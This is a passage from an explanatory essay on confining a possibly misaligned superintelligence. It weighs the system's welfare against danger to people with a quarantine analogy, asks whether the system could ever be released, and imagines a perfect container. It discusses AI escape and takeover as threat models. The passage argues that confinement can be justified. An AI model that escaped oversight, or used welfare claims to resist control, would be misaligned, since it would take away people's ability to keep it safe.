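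A better reply is that the system may have interests, but the danger to people can justify confining it. Governments sometimes quarantine people who have done nothing wrong but may carry a deadly infection. Most of us think this is permissible if the danger is grave and no milder measure would work. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so the case for confining it would be far stronger. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman as saying that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems.

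Quarantine also has limits that containment may lack. It ends when the danger has passed, and the authorities owe the person decent conditions while it lasts. If good behaviour in a box can never prove that a superintelligence is safe, its captors may never have grounds to release it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Long compares the lasting mistreatment of AI systems under human control to factory farming.

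*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that people need not choose between AI safety and AI welfare, because many measures would serve both. For example, better methods for finding out what a system wants would help people detect hostility and avoid frustrating harmless desires. Such measures would reduce the conflict, but a system that wants to harm people would still have to be contained. The surest way to avoid wronging a mind by imprisoning it is not to create one that people would have to imprison, so this objection supports prohibiting such systems more than releasing them.

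### What would remain if containment worked

Suppose engineers built a container that blocked every harmful action of any AI inside it and allowed every harmless one, at no cost. The dilemma about alignment would fail, since a misaligned superintelligence could not escape. MIRI's prediction of extinction would not apply to a system in the container, and scientists could agree that developers had met the technical condition in the October 2025 call. The call's condition about public support would still have to be met. Enforcement would also remain a problem, because a reckless developer could run a superintelligence outside the container.

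The doubts of LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor would apply even if containment worked perfectly, because a defence against a dangerous agent is wasted if that agent never appears. But their objection matters in practice only because containment takes money and makes systems less useful.

Even if the imaginary container existed, there would be another case for prohibiting superintelligence. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than the escape of a rogue system. The container would block recipes for weapons because they are harmful, but somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and a government that owned the container could decide to allow weapons for its own army.

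Perfect containment would make the moral objection stronger. A mistreated mind might attract attention or escape if its containment were flawed, but if it were perfect, the mind's owners could hold it for as long as they liked.
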